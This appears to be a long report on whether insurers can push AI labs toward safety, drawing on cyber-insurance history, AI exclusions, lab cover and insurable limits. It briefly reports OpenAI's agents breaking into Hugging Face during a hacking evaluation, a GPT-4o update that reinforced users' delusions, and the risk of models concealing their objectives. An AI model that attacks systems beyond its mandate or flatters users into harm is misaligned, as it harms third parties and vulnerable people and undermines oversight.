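| Penetration test | Whether hired specialists can break in | Weaknesses outside the part they test, or that appear later |

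Insurers also make some safeguards a condition of cover. The most common is multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Many also want endpoint detection, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. Allianz refused to insure an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and managed its backups poorly.

Some insurers keep scanning customers' systems during the policy year and warn customers about new dangers. In March 2024, for example, insurers told policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and how to fix it. The insurer Coalition runs decoy computers that attract criminals and reveal their latest methods.

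Hartford sent its own engineers to inspect boilers, whereas a cyber insurer that uses a questionnaire relies on the customer's own answers. An insurer can also scan a customer's systems from outside, and can do so every day, while an engineer might inspect only four times a year. An outside scan of a frontier lab might find an exposed server, but it would not show whether the lab's newest model could help someone make a weapon.

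Insurers could examine security more closely, but customers and brokers prefer a quick, undemanding assessment. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers keep using questionnaires because they fear losing business to less demanding rivals.

### Scarce data and crude prices

Schwarcz and Wolff trace cyber insurers' poor record on security first to a lack of data. For years the law required companies to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, and most companies did not disclose the others because they wanted to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The first policies covered little besides data breaches, partly because insurers had some data on those.

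Even good records go out of date because attackers, unlike physical hazards such as rust, change their methods when defences improve. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared for a surge in ransomware, attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims.

Data is still scarce. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites research that found only marginal improvement, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, expects that insurers will need decades to build a solid record of claims.

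Without such a record, insurers have struggled to tell which safeguards work. A claims file may show what an attack cost but not whether the company had installed a particular safeguard or set it up correctly. Insurers have therefore required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication without strong evidence of which prevents the most losses.

Cyber insurers have also struggled to reward careful customers. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. If two retailers of the same size pay the same premium, neither saves anything on insurance by improving its security. The share of a reduction in risk that the insurer reflects in its price, *f* in the earlier arithmetic, is then close to zero.

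A study that Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen summarizes in Pain and Romanosky's report supports much of this. It used a large insurance broker's American data on policies sold from 2019 to 2022. Specialist companies scan networks and give each firm a security score, which helps predict attacks. In the study, these scores had no meaningful effect on the premiums firms paid. Insurers mainly protected themselves by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large firms.

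A firm's own answers to a security survey did help predict whether it obtained cover. Insurers were therefore screening customers, but with information the customers supplied. Ning cautions that the scores may be available only to large insurers, and that scoring companies sometimes revise them after an attack, which makes the scores look more predictive than they were.

Schwarcz and Wolff's last concern is that an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could cause catastrophic losses by hitting customers in every country and industry at once. Insurers therefore limit the cover they sell. Many also exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and insurers have at times asked the government to cover the worst losses.

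### Why insurers rarely see incident reports

The victim of a cyberattack usually hires a forensic firm to find the cause, but the insurer seldom sees the results in writing. Hartford, by contrast, had its own adjuster search the wreckage for the cause after a boiler exploded.

The reason is legal privilege. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. But privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely. If the victim's lawyer hires the forensic firm, the lawyer can argue that these rules protect the firm's findings. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

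For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about this practice. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements. One investigator had learned never to comment on a client's security, even if the password was "passw0rd". Lawyers also often limited which employees could see the findings, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

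Insurers "virtually never" received written material from the investigators. They usually got a phone call with the lawyer, which one insurer compared to "a game of telephone" because the facts had passed through so many people. Some lawyers showed slides but would not let insurers copy or photograph them. After the ransomware losses of 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's ransomware model from their own understanding and "not from real data."

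Insurers had reasons to accept this secrecy. A cyber policy often covers lawsuits as well as repairs, so a report that hurt the customer in court could also cost the insurer money. Insurers also worried that demanding reports would drive customers away, and some admitted they would not know how to use one. This is a real case of the danger described earlier, in which a liability insurer gains more from avoiding blame than from preventing harm. The secrecy also denies the insurer information it could use to prevent an attack on another customer.

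Some insurers were starting to resist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it received the report, and another had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over all such reports. A third held discussions after it had paid, hoping customers would speak more freely, but they often did not.

Courts have also narrowed this privilege. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post on a data-breach website, lists four such cases since 2020, beginning with one against the bank Capital One. It also reports two lawyers' advice to assume that privilege won't cover communications with a forensic firm, and to give important updates by phone where possible. Weaker privilege could therefore leave insurers with fewer written records to ask for. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation itself while requiring victims to disclose specific evidence about what happened.

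A frontier lab that expected lawsuits would have the same reason to hide the details of an accident. Its insurer would need the policy to include a right to those details.

### A profitable insurer can have unsafe customers

Cyber insurers have survived better than their lack of data might suggest. The usual measure is the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. Trout puts a normal target at 40% to 60%. The ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4% in 2017, the year the destructive NotPetya cyberattack spread around the world and caused roughly $3 billion in insured losses.

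However, the $3 billion is an estimate for the whole attack, while the ratio covers only American cyber policies. Much of the loss may have fallen on insurers in other countries or on other kinds of policy, so the low ratio does not prove that American cyber insurers had priced such an attack correctly.

In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. Early estimates put insured losses at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, but Trout puts the total cost in the tens of billions, so most of it was uninsured. Premiums did not rise much afterward.

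The exception to this good record came in 2020 and 2021, when loss ratios rose sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff take the ransomware surge as evidence that insurers understood little about the risk. Trout blames the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen, for sending employees home to work on less secure systems. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels.

None of these figures can show whether customers became safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $40 million in claims, a ratio of 40%. If attacks double and claims rise to $80 million, the insurer can restore that ratio by doubling its premiums to $200 million. If better security instead halves the original claims to $20 million and competition halves premiums to $50 million, the ratio is again 40%.

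Insurers can also protect their profits by covering less, through exclusions and low limits. Trout acknowledges this, and also that accurate pricing for the whole market is little evidence that each customer's price is accurate.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares insurers' loss ratios to look for an effect on safety. Among the twenty largest American cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios consistently had ratios more than 20% lower than the market's. The paper argues that accurate pricing alone cannot explain so large a gap, and that these insurers must also have reduced losses by choosing customers carefully, requiring safeguards and advising customers.

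The figures show that some cyber insurers do much better than others, but not how much of the difference comes from preventing attacks. Insurers can make customers safer by requiring safeguards and giving advice. They can also improve their own results by choosing customers carefully, but that may only send the riskiest companies to another insurer. Part of the gap could be luck, particularly if different insurers did best each year.

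### Are insured companies attacked less often?

After the ransomware losses, insurers demanded better security from applicants. Trout says insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, cited by Pain and Romanosky, 76% of companies said they had spent more on security in order to apply for cyber insurance. Another security vendor, Delinea, found that about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both vendors profit from such purchases, and companies may not use the products well. Even so, insurers' demands probably caused at least some of this spending.

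Some of the safeguards that insurers require probably work. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that a research centre at the broker Marsh McLennan found that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. That would reduce ten events among a hundred companies to between eight and nine. But companies that hold rehearsals may also be more careful in other ways, so the rehearsals may not account for the whole difference.

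Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports fewer breaches at large companies with separate cyber policies, but this may be because better-run companies are more likely to buy them.

Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, makes a more careful comparison. It uses more than a decade of records on Marsh clients with revenues below $1 billion. It groups companies whose risk had followed a similar path, then compares those that bought cyber insurance with those that did not, adjusting for size, industry, location and year.

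The study tested whether buying insurance makes a ransomware attack more likely, since criminals might prefer victims whose insurer can fund a ransom, and insured companies might become careless. It found no evidence that it does. Ning's summary reports a similar result, but the study it summarizes also used a large broker's records and has a link to St. Gallen, so the two studies may not be independent.

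Marsh, which sells insurance, subtitled its study with the claim that buying cover "Doesn't Change Your Risk". That overstates the evidence, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. The result is still evidence against insurance preventing many attacks, since a large benefit should have shown up as a fall in risk among buyers. The safeguards insurers required could have helped, with the benefit offset by buyers taking less care once insured. The records also go back to years when insurers demanded much less, which would hide a recent improvement. The study counted attacks but didn't measure the damage they did.

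Insurers may do more good by limiting the damage from attacks. They arrange investigators, lawyers and recovery specialists in advance, often at a discount, and these services account for about 52% of claims spending. *Insurance and enterprise*, which draws on interviews with industry insiders, argues that insurers govern "in support of enterprise, not security for its own sake". Very strict requirements would prevent some attacks but would also drive customers away, so helping victims recover suits both insurers and customers. This help works when a company can restore its files from a backup, but it would be much less useful after someone had used an AI model to release a dangerous biological virus.

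### Would AI be worse?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find most AI risks even harder to manage than cyber risks. Companies often don't have to report AI failures, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, for instance, the victim sees only the attack. AI also changes quickly, and experts agree less about how to make a model safe than about how to secure a network. Few insurers employ people who could judge a model's safety, and AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, so there may be no single department that develops this expertise. Many companies also rely on the same few models.

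They make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and may become frequent enough to supply good data. For most other AI risks, they want the law to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of relying on insurers. They admit that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards. But they point out that the United States did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting. They attribute the delay partly to officials' expectation that insurers would collect the data.

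Trout agrees about the need for transparency and the trouble with lawyers, but is more hopeful about assessment. Testers can attack an AI model repeatedly and cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. An insurer can also require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. An equivalent for AI is hard to find, because multi-factor authentication is a standard product that thousands of companies can install, while a lab may have to design new safeguards for each model.

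Trout's other reply is that even crude prices can limit how much risky activity a company undertakes. Suppose an insurer charges an AI company $2 for every $100 of sales, whatever its safeguards. This premium gives the company no reason to make its existing services safer, but it can stop the company from launching a risky new one. If the new service would earn a profit of $1 on every $100 of sales before insurance, it would lose $1 after the premium, so the company would not launch it.

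This argument holds for services that barely make a profit. But a service that earned $30 on every $100 of sales would go ahead with or without the premium, and a lab racing for a dominant position might accept losses for years. A premium tied to sales would also miss unreleased models that a lab uses internally. The insurer could cover those models by basing the premium on computing power instead. However, a careful lab would still pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount.

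## What insurance do AI labs have today?

Frontier labs buy insurance, but their publicly known cover is small compared with the claims they face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was too high. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), a summary of that report, notes that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, so the cover was worth at most 0.5% of that amount.

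OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A California judge had just given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which the company was to pay partly from its own funds. If a policy with OpenAI's reported limit covered copyright claims, it would have paid a fifth of the settlement.

A year later Anthropic described its insurance in a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also said that its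 current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it warned that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of how much cover it holds. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders cannot complain later that they weren't warned, so they have a reason to mention every danger they can think of. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for it, and a catastrophe would cost far more.

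### Which policies might pay?

A large company usually buys several liability policies, each for a different kind of loss. Their wording varies, but the table shows how four common types might apply to a lab.

| Policy | What it normally covers | An AI loss it might cover | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, damage to property, and some other harms such as libel | A chatbot's advice leads a user to a serious injury | Purely financial losses |
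| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a product or service fails | A coding model deletes a client's database | Injuries, and often harm to people who aren't customers |
| Cyber | Hacking, data theft and computer failures | An intruder steals users' conversations | Harm that a model causes without any security breach at the lab |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against the company's leaders, and often shareholders' suits against the company | Shareholders allege that managers hid a model's dangers | The losses of the people whom the model harmed |

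A lab could hold all four policies in the table and still pay for most of a serious loss itself. In the earlier example, criminals use a lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The lab's cyber policy would probably not pay, because nobody broke into the lab's network. Its technology policy might not either, since the hospital was not a customer. If a patient died, general liability might cover the family's claim, but it usually excludes financial losses such as the hospital's lost income.

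Insurers wrote many of these policies without AI in mind. When a policy's wording neither grants nor excludes cover for an AI loss, lawyers call this silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed AI losses under general liability, professional liability and cyber policies because nothing in the policies excluded them. For example, if a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no peanuts, a policy that covers injuries to customers would probably pay for a resulting allergic reaction, as it would if a waiter had made the mistake.

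Silent cover helps the restaurant but does nothing for safety, because an insurer that has not thought about a risk has not charged for it or asked how the customer controls it. About twenty years ago, insurers found that they were paying in the same way for hacking and data theft under ordinary policies. They responded by excluding cyber losses and selling separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same thing happening with AI, but faster.

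### How insurers are excluding AI

Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices. If one defective heater leads to a $20,000 claim, a thousand could cost the insurer $20 million. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price this risk.

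In January 2026 Verisk, an American company that drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reproduces Verisk's descriptions of three of them. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Form CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so an insurer can refuse libel claims over AI-written advertisements and still pay when someone gets hurt. Form CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from the cover a business has for products it has sold and work it has finished.

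CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. Lyons's vision system might fall outside this definition because it only sorts goods, unless a court counts its classification of each item as a response.

The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could cause just as much trouble. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to draft the safety instructions for a ladder, rewrites most of them, and a buyer later falls. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the manufacturer could argue that it arose out of the engineer's work. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions cover.

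W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. The exclusion removes cover for claims that arise from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, generative or not. Read literally, it would leave a company without cover if shareholders sued its managers for exaggerating what its AI could do.

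There is little evidence of how widely insurers have adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the Verisk forms, and described "an industry-wide reaction to the explosion of AI". McMullin expects many of them to adopt the forms soon. But a filing only lets an insurer attach a form to its policies, so a rise in filings does not show how many customers have lost cover.

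These exclusions remove a small part of the policy for a restaurant or a ladder maker, but a frontier lab's business is generative AI. A lab's general liability policy with CG 40 47 attached would cover little more than ordinary accidents on its premises, such as a visitor slipping in the lobby.

Once an insurer excludes AI losses, it also has little reason to ask how its customers use AI. But customers can see from the exclusion that they aren't covered, and some will look for separate cover from an insurer with a reason to ask.

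### Who buys the new AI policies?

A small specialist market for AI insurance already exists. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold AI cover since 2018, mainly to companies that sell AI tools and guarantee their performance. Suppose a vendor promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and an agreed test finds that it catches only 90%. The vendor owes its client compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. The test result triggers the payment, so nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless.

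Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its original policy pays for losses and legal claims when a system performs worse than it did at the start. For example, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy in answering questions falls from 95% to 85%. It might not cover an error if the chatbot is still 95% accurate, because the insurer expected some errors when it set the price.

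The start-up Testudo mainly insures businesses that use generative AI against lawsuits, such as those over output that copies someone else's work. An outsider has to make a claim for the cover to apply; a drop in the AI's performance is not enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers cover tied to its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

Early policy limits in this market ranged from a few million dollars to the low tens of millions. That may be enough for a retailer with a faulty chatbot, but a $25 million policy would have covered less than 2% of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

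Most of these policies insure businesses that use AI or build products on it, not the labs that develop the underlying models. The insurer can ask a retailer what its chatbot is allowed to do and whether staff check its answers. But the insurer has no contract with the lab, so it cannot demand the lab's internal test results or send anyone to inspect an unreleased model.

The specialists could still put some indirect pressure on labs. If one lab's model led to more claims than another's, an insurer could charge more to businesses that used it, and the lab might lose customers. This would give labs a reason to build models that give correct refunds and don't delete databases. It would give them much less reason to guard against biological weapons, since a retailer's insurer would not expect to pay for an attack by a stranger who used the same model.

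Labs also in effect insure their customers by offering indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. These reassure business customers who fear, for instance, a copyright suit over a model's output. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. An ordinary insurer would set a limit and worry about how many customers might claim together, since one court ruling against a widely used model could bring many claims. Anthropic may end up making more of these promises. According to Nolan, the company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection.

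### The claims that labs already face

The largest known claims against AI labs are over copyright. Groups of authors and the New York Times are suing OpenAI, and Semafor puts the possible damages in the billions. Liability insurance is poorly suited to these claims because insurance works best for accidents, whereas a lab chooses what to train its models on. Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing. Even an insurer that agreed to cover these claims would learn more about its risk from the lab's lawyers than from the lab's safety tests.

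Injury claims give an insurer a better reason to examine the model itself. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT is suing OpenAI, and seven more families filed the suits mentioned earlier. An insurer that had to pay such claims would want to know how the model responds to users in distress, how the lab tests this, and what the lab does when it finds a problem. Each claim may be small for a company of this size, but so many people use the same model that one bad pattern of behaviour could produce many claims.

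The newest large case concerns harm an AI system caused during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

It is hard to say which of OpenAI's policies, if any, would pay. A cyber policy mainly protects a company against intruders, but here the company's own agents were the intruders. A technology policy may not apply because OpenAI was running a test, not serving a customer. An insurer might also argue that the break-in was deliberate, and a court would then have to decide whether an agent's choice to attack counts as OpenAI's intention. California law also forbids insurers to pay fines, penalties or restitution in cases that the attorney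 general brings under the state's unfair competition law, so OpenAI would have to pay those sums itself in such a case.

This case is the closest to the harms that insurance-backed inspection would need to prevent, because an inspector could have asked before the test how OpenAI isolated its agents. But an insurer would have had no financial reason to ask unless its policy covered the resulting losses.

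Labs can also face expenses from regulators. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Responding to such a demand can be expensive even if no lawsuit follows, and insurance policies differ on whether they cover that expense.

### Can a lab do without an insurer's approval?

Hartford could make mill owners repair their boilers because few of them dared to lose their insurance. The richest labs have much less to fear from losing theirs. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale in November and sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total of $117.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It already had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).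 Before fees and any spending since, Anthropic would have almost $249 billion, enough to pay the copyright settlement more than 160 times.

Anthropic would need about 8% of that money to pay the sudden $20 billion bill that Trout used to test AI companies' finances. Only much larger losses would make it judgment-proof, and insurers may not be able to cover enough of those losses to change its incentives.

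Anthropic has other uses for its cash, though. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash it holds. A $20 billion bill would leave less money for those purchases, so the company might pay a reasonable premium to insure against it. Investors might also be less willing to fund the company after a disaster. An insurer could raise both points in a negotiation, but neither would give it the power to stop a release.

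Outside shareholders have little power to insist on insurance. The companies that privately bought $26.0 billion of shares received a class with almost no voting rights. A special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board, and it could press for outside inspection without an insurer's involvement.

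Directors' and officers' insurance may be the policy a listed lab would least want to lose, because few people want to serve on a public company's board without it. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. But the insurer mainly needs to know whether the company has told shareholders the truth. Anthropic's prospectus spends about 94 pages on risks, by Nolan's count, including the possibility that its models will conceal their objectives. These disclosures protect the insurer by making it harder for shareholders to claim that the company misled them, but they don't make the models safer.

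An insurer could threaten to cancel a lab's liability cover unless the lab delayed a model or gave an inspector access to unreleased systems. In 2025, OpenAI would have lost at most $300 million of protection, half a percent of what it had raised. A lab in that position could refuse, let the policy lapse and pay its own claims.

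## How much of a catastrophic AI loss can be insured?

A lab can ignore an insurer that offers $300 million of cover, but it would find $20 billion of cover much harder to give up. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would also have a strong reason to inspect the lab. Whether insurers could offer that much depends on how well frontier AI meets the usual tests of an insurable risk.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout wrote with contributors from insurers, universities and AI labs, lists five such tests. The table applies them to a small AI risk and a very large one.

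| Test | A retailer's faulty chatbot | A catastrophe caused by a lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent customers | Thousands of retailers, though most rely on a few models | A handful of labs that use similar methods |
| Accidental losses | Usually | Sometimes a criminal's deliberate act, or a risk the lab knew about |
| Definite time, place, amount and cause | Usually clear from the customer's complaint | Possibly hard to trace, with damage that continues for years |
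| Calculable chance of loss | Testers can ask the chatbot thousands of questions | No past cases |
| Affordable premium | Yes | Only for a small part of the loss |

Insurability is a matter of degree. A bold insurer may accept a risk that fails a test of insurability, as nuclear insurers did, though they kept their coverage limits low.

An accident here means a loss that the policyholder did not intend. If terrorists misuse a lab's model, the attack is deliberate but can still be an accident for the lab. Cases are harder to classify when the lab released a model despite worrying test results, or when an AI agent chose to do harm. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum warn in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts, a distinction on which cyber policies depend.

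AI losses can also be hard to classify. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four: a payment fraud using faked video or audio, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and a breakdown at an important AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the two firms did not say which policy would pay for each.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks into four kinds by how complex they are and how long it takes to respond to them. AI could cause losses of all four kinds. Private insurance works best for simple risks, such as a chatbot's false statement about one person. A nuclear accident is fairly simple in this sense, but its effects last for decades and the state often has to help pay. Financial crises are complex and fast, while environmental damage is complex and slow, and private insurers have struggled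 with both.

Tran also argues that nobody knows the full range of AI harms, let alone their probabilities. That makes pricing difficult but not hopeless. Nuclear insurers judged their risk better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study of their premiums, which implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated once in 20,000.

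But a rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years would have produced about eleven such accidents in the 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. Either reactors became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic. The insurers could survive overestimating the risk, and they had decades to correct the mistake. By contrast, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a price that was right in January could be badly wrong by December.

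### When many policies fail together

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year in total. The standard deviation for a single policy, σ, is about $10 million. For *n* policies, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two policies: 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

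If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the insurer's annual payout is about $100 million. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about $330 million. If the policies always pay out together, it is about $1 billion, because the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

Even a weak correlation between losses removes most of the benefit of pooling. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3 times the expected claims, about the same as for the single car owner in the earlier example. Increasing the number of policies to 10,000 lowers this ratio only to 3.15, whereas with independent losses it would fall from 1 to 0.1.

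Correlation also makes cover expensive. Regulators often require an insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If losses are independent, $400 million is enough, because a year with more than four claims would happen only about once in 300 years. If all the policies produce claims together, the insurer needs the full $10 billion. Suppose investors want 10% a year for putting this money at risk. Their return adds $400,000 to the cost of each policy if losses are independent and $10 million if they all happen together, although the expected loss per policy is $1 million in both cases. A customer might pay $1.4 million for $100 million of cover but would probably refuse to pay $11 million.

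Strict liability could raise the price further. In an abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, Mark Geistfeld argues that it would make companies insure against injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and that customers would pay for both through higher prices. This objection is strongest for everyday injuries. A strict rule limited to catastrophes, as Trout proposes, would duplicate much less insurance.

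AI losses could be correlated because many businesses use the same models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. The update changed every product that relied on that version of the model.

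Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families, from copyright disputes to physical accidents. The family most likely to hit many companies at once is failures in the AI supply chain, such as a model being corrupted or suddenly becoming unavailable. Their example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on July 1. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in three days, but a similar order against an established model could disrupt thousands of businesses.

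An insurer would struggle to estimate its share of such a loss. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but not what it uses Claude for. The same outage might stop one customer's sales but only inconvenience another.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that false statements by chatbots met all their tests of insurability. They judged that dependence on a few models failed three tests, because losses aren't independent, the total has no clear maximum, and nobody would pay a premium that reflected the risk. They found no product that covered the combined losses of many policyholders when one model fails.

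They also explain why such a failure is harder to insure than a hurricane, which has a name, a date and a measurable wind speed, and does the most damage along its path. A faulty model may have no obvious starting date and can affect customers on every continent.

Businesses can reduce the danger by keeping a second provider ready, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most developers of AI applications already do. Providers also repair flaws quickly. But researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even among companies with different providers (Rosanes 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). For example, one trick may defeat the safeguards on several labs' models, and one court ruling could make every AI developer liable for something new.

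An insurer that covered a lab would also face correlated losses. The policy limit would cap what it owed for the lab. But the same disaster could bring claims from the lab's customers and directors, whom the insurer might cover under other policies, and lower the value of any technology shares the insurer owned.

### The most that insurers could pay

Trout estimates that the largest single property or liability policies are in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, for a total of no more than about $20 billion. Trout bases a test of AI companies' finances on that ceiling. By comparison, the policy that Trout's employer advertises for AI agents covers up to $50 million.

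In 2023, American property and casualty insurers together held a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is money beyond what they expect to owe. It has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes as well as AI. By Trout's rough estimate, the limits on all American policies add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion, so the surplus is only 2% to 4% of that total. This normally works because losses such as house fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so insurers don't have to pay out on every policy at once.

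A fully insured AI disaster costing $500 billion would use up 45% of insurers' combined surplus. If insurers together agreed to risk 5% of that surplus on a single AI disaster, they could pay $55 billion. Foreign reinsurers could add to this, but no insurer would want to bet much of its capital on one event it could not price.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a similar threshold. It predicts that insurers will offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. The CrowdStrike failure, which cost tens of billions of dollars, could fall below that threshold. The September 11 attacks, which cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost it about $20 trillion, would be well above it.

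### What a limit does to the insurer's motive

Suppose a lab has a policy with a $2 billion limit and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected cost to society is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the insurer would lose money by funding it. Even at Trout's ceiling of $20 billion, the insurer's expected cost would be $20 million a year, still less than the cost of the safeguard.

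For the largest losses, the lab may have more money at stake than its insurer. A lab with $200 billion in assets would lose all of them in the disaster, so its expected loss is $200 million a year, a hundred times the insurer's. The insurer might still see the danger more clearly than an overconfident lab.

The insurer has a stronger motive to prevent smaller disasters. If the annual chance of a loss above its $2 billion limit were 1 in 50, it would expect to pay $40 million a year for such losses and would support a $20 million safeguard. But it would pay the same amount for any loss above the limit, so it would choose safeguards that prevented the most accidents over those that prevented the worst ones.

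Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because no victims, courts or insurers would remain. An insurer that nominally covered extinction would never have to pay a claim, so it would have no financial reason to prevent extinction. The same is true of a disaster that left people alive but destroyed the courts and the financial system.

### How insurers met earlier surprises

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism coverage in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. The September 11 attacks then cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event.

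After the September 11 attacks, according to Trout, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism or sharply raised the price of covering it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The shortage also hurt businesses that the attacks had not touched. Major construction projects stopped because banks required borrowers to insure against terrorism and borrowers could no longer buy that cover. Insurers returned to the market after Congress created a government backstop, a promise to pay part of any very large loss.

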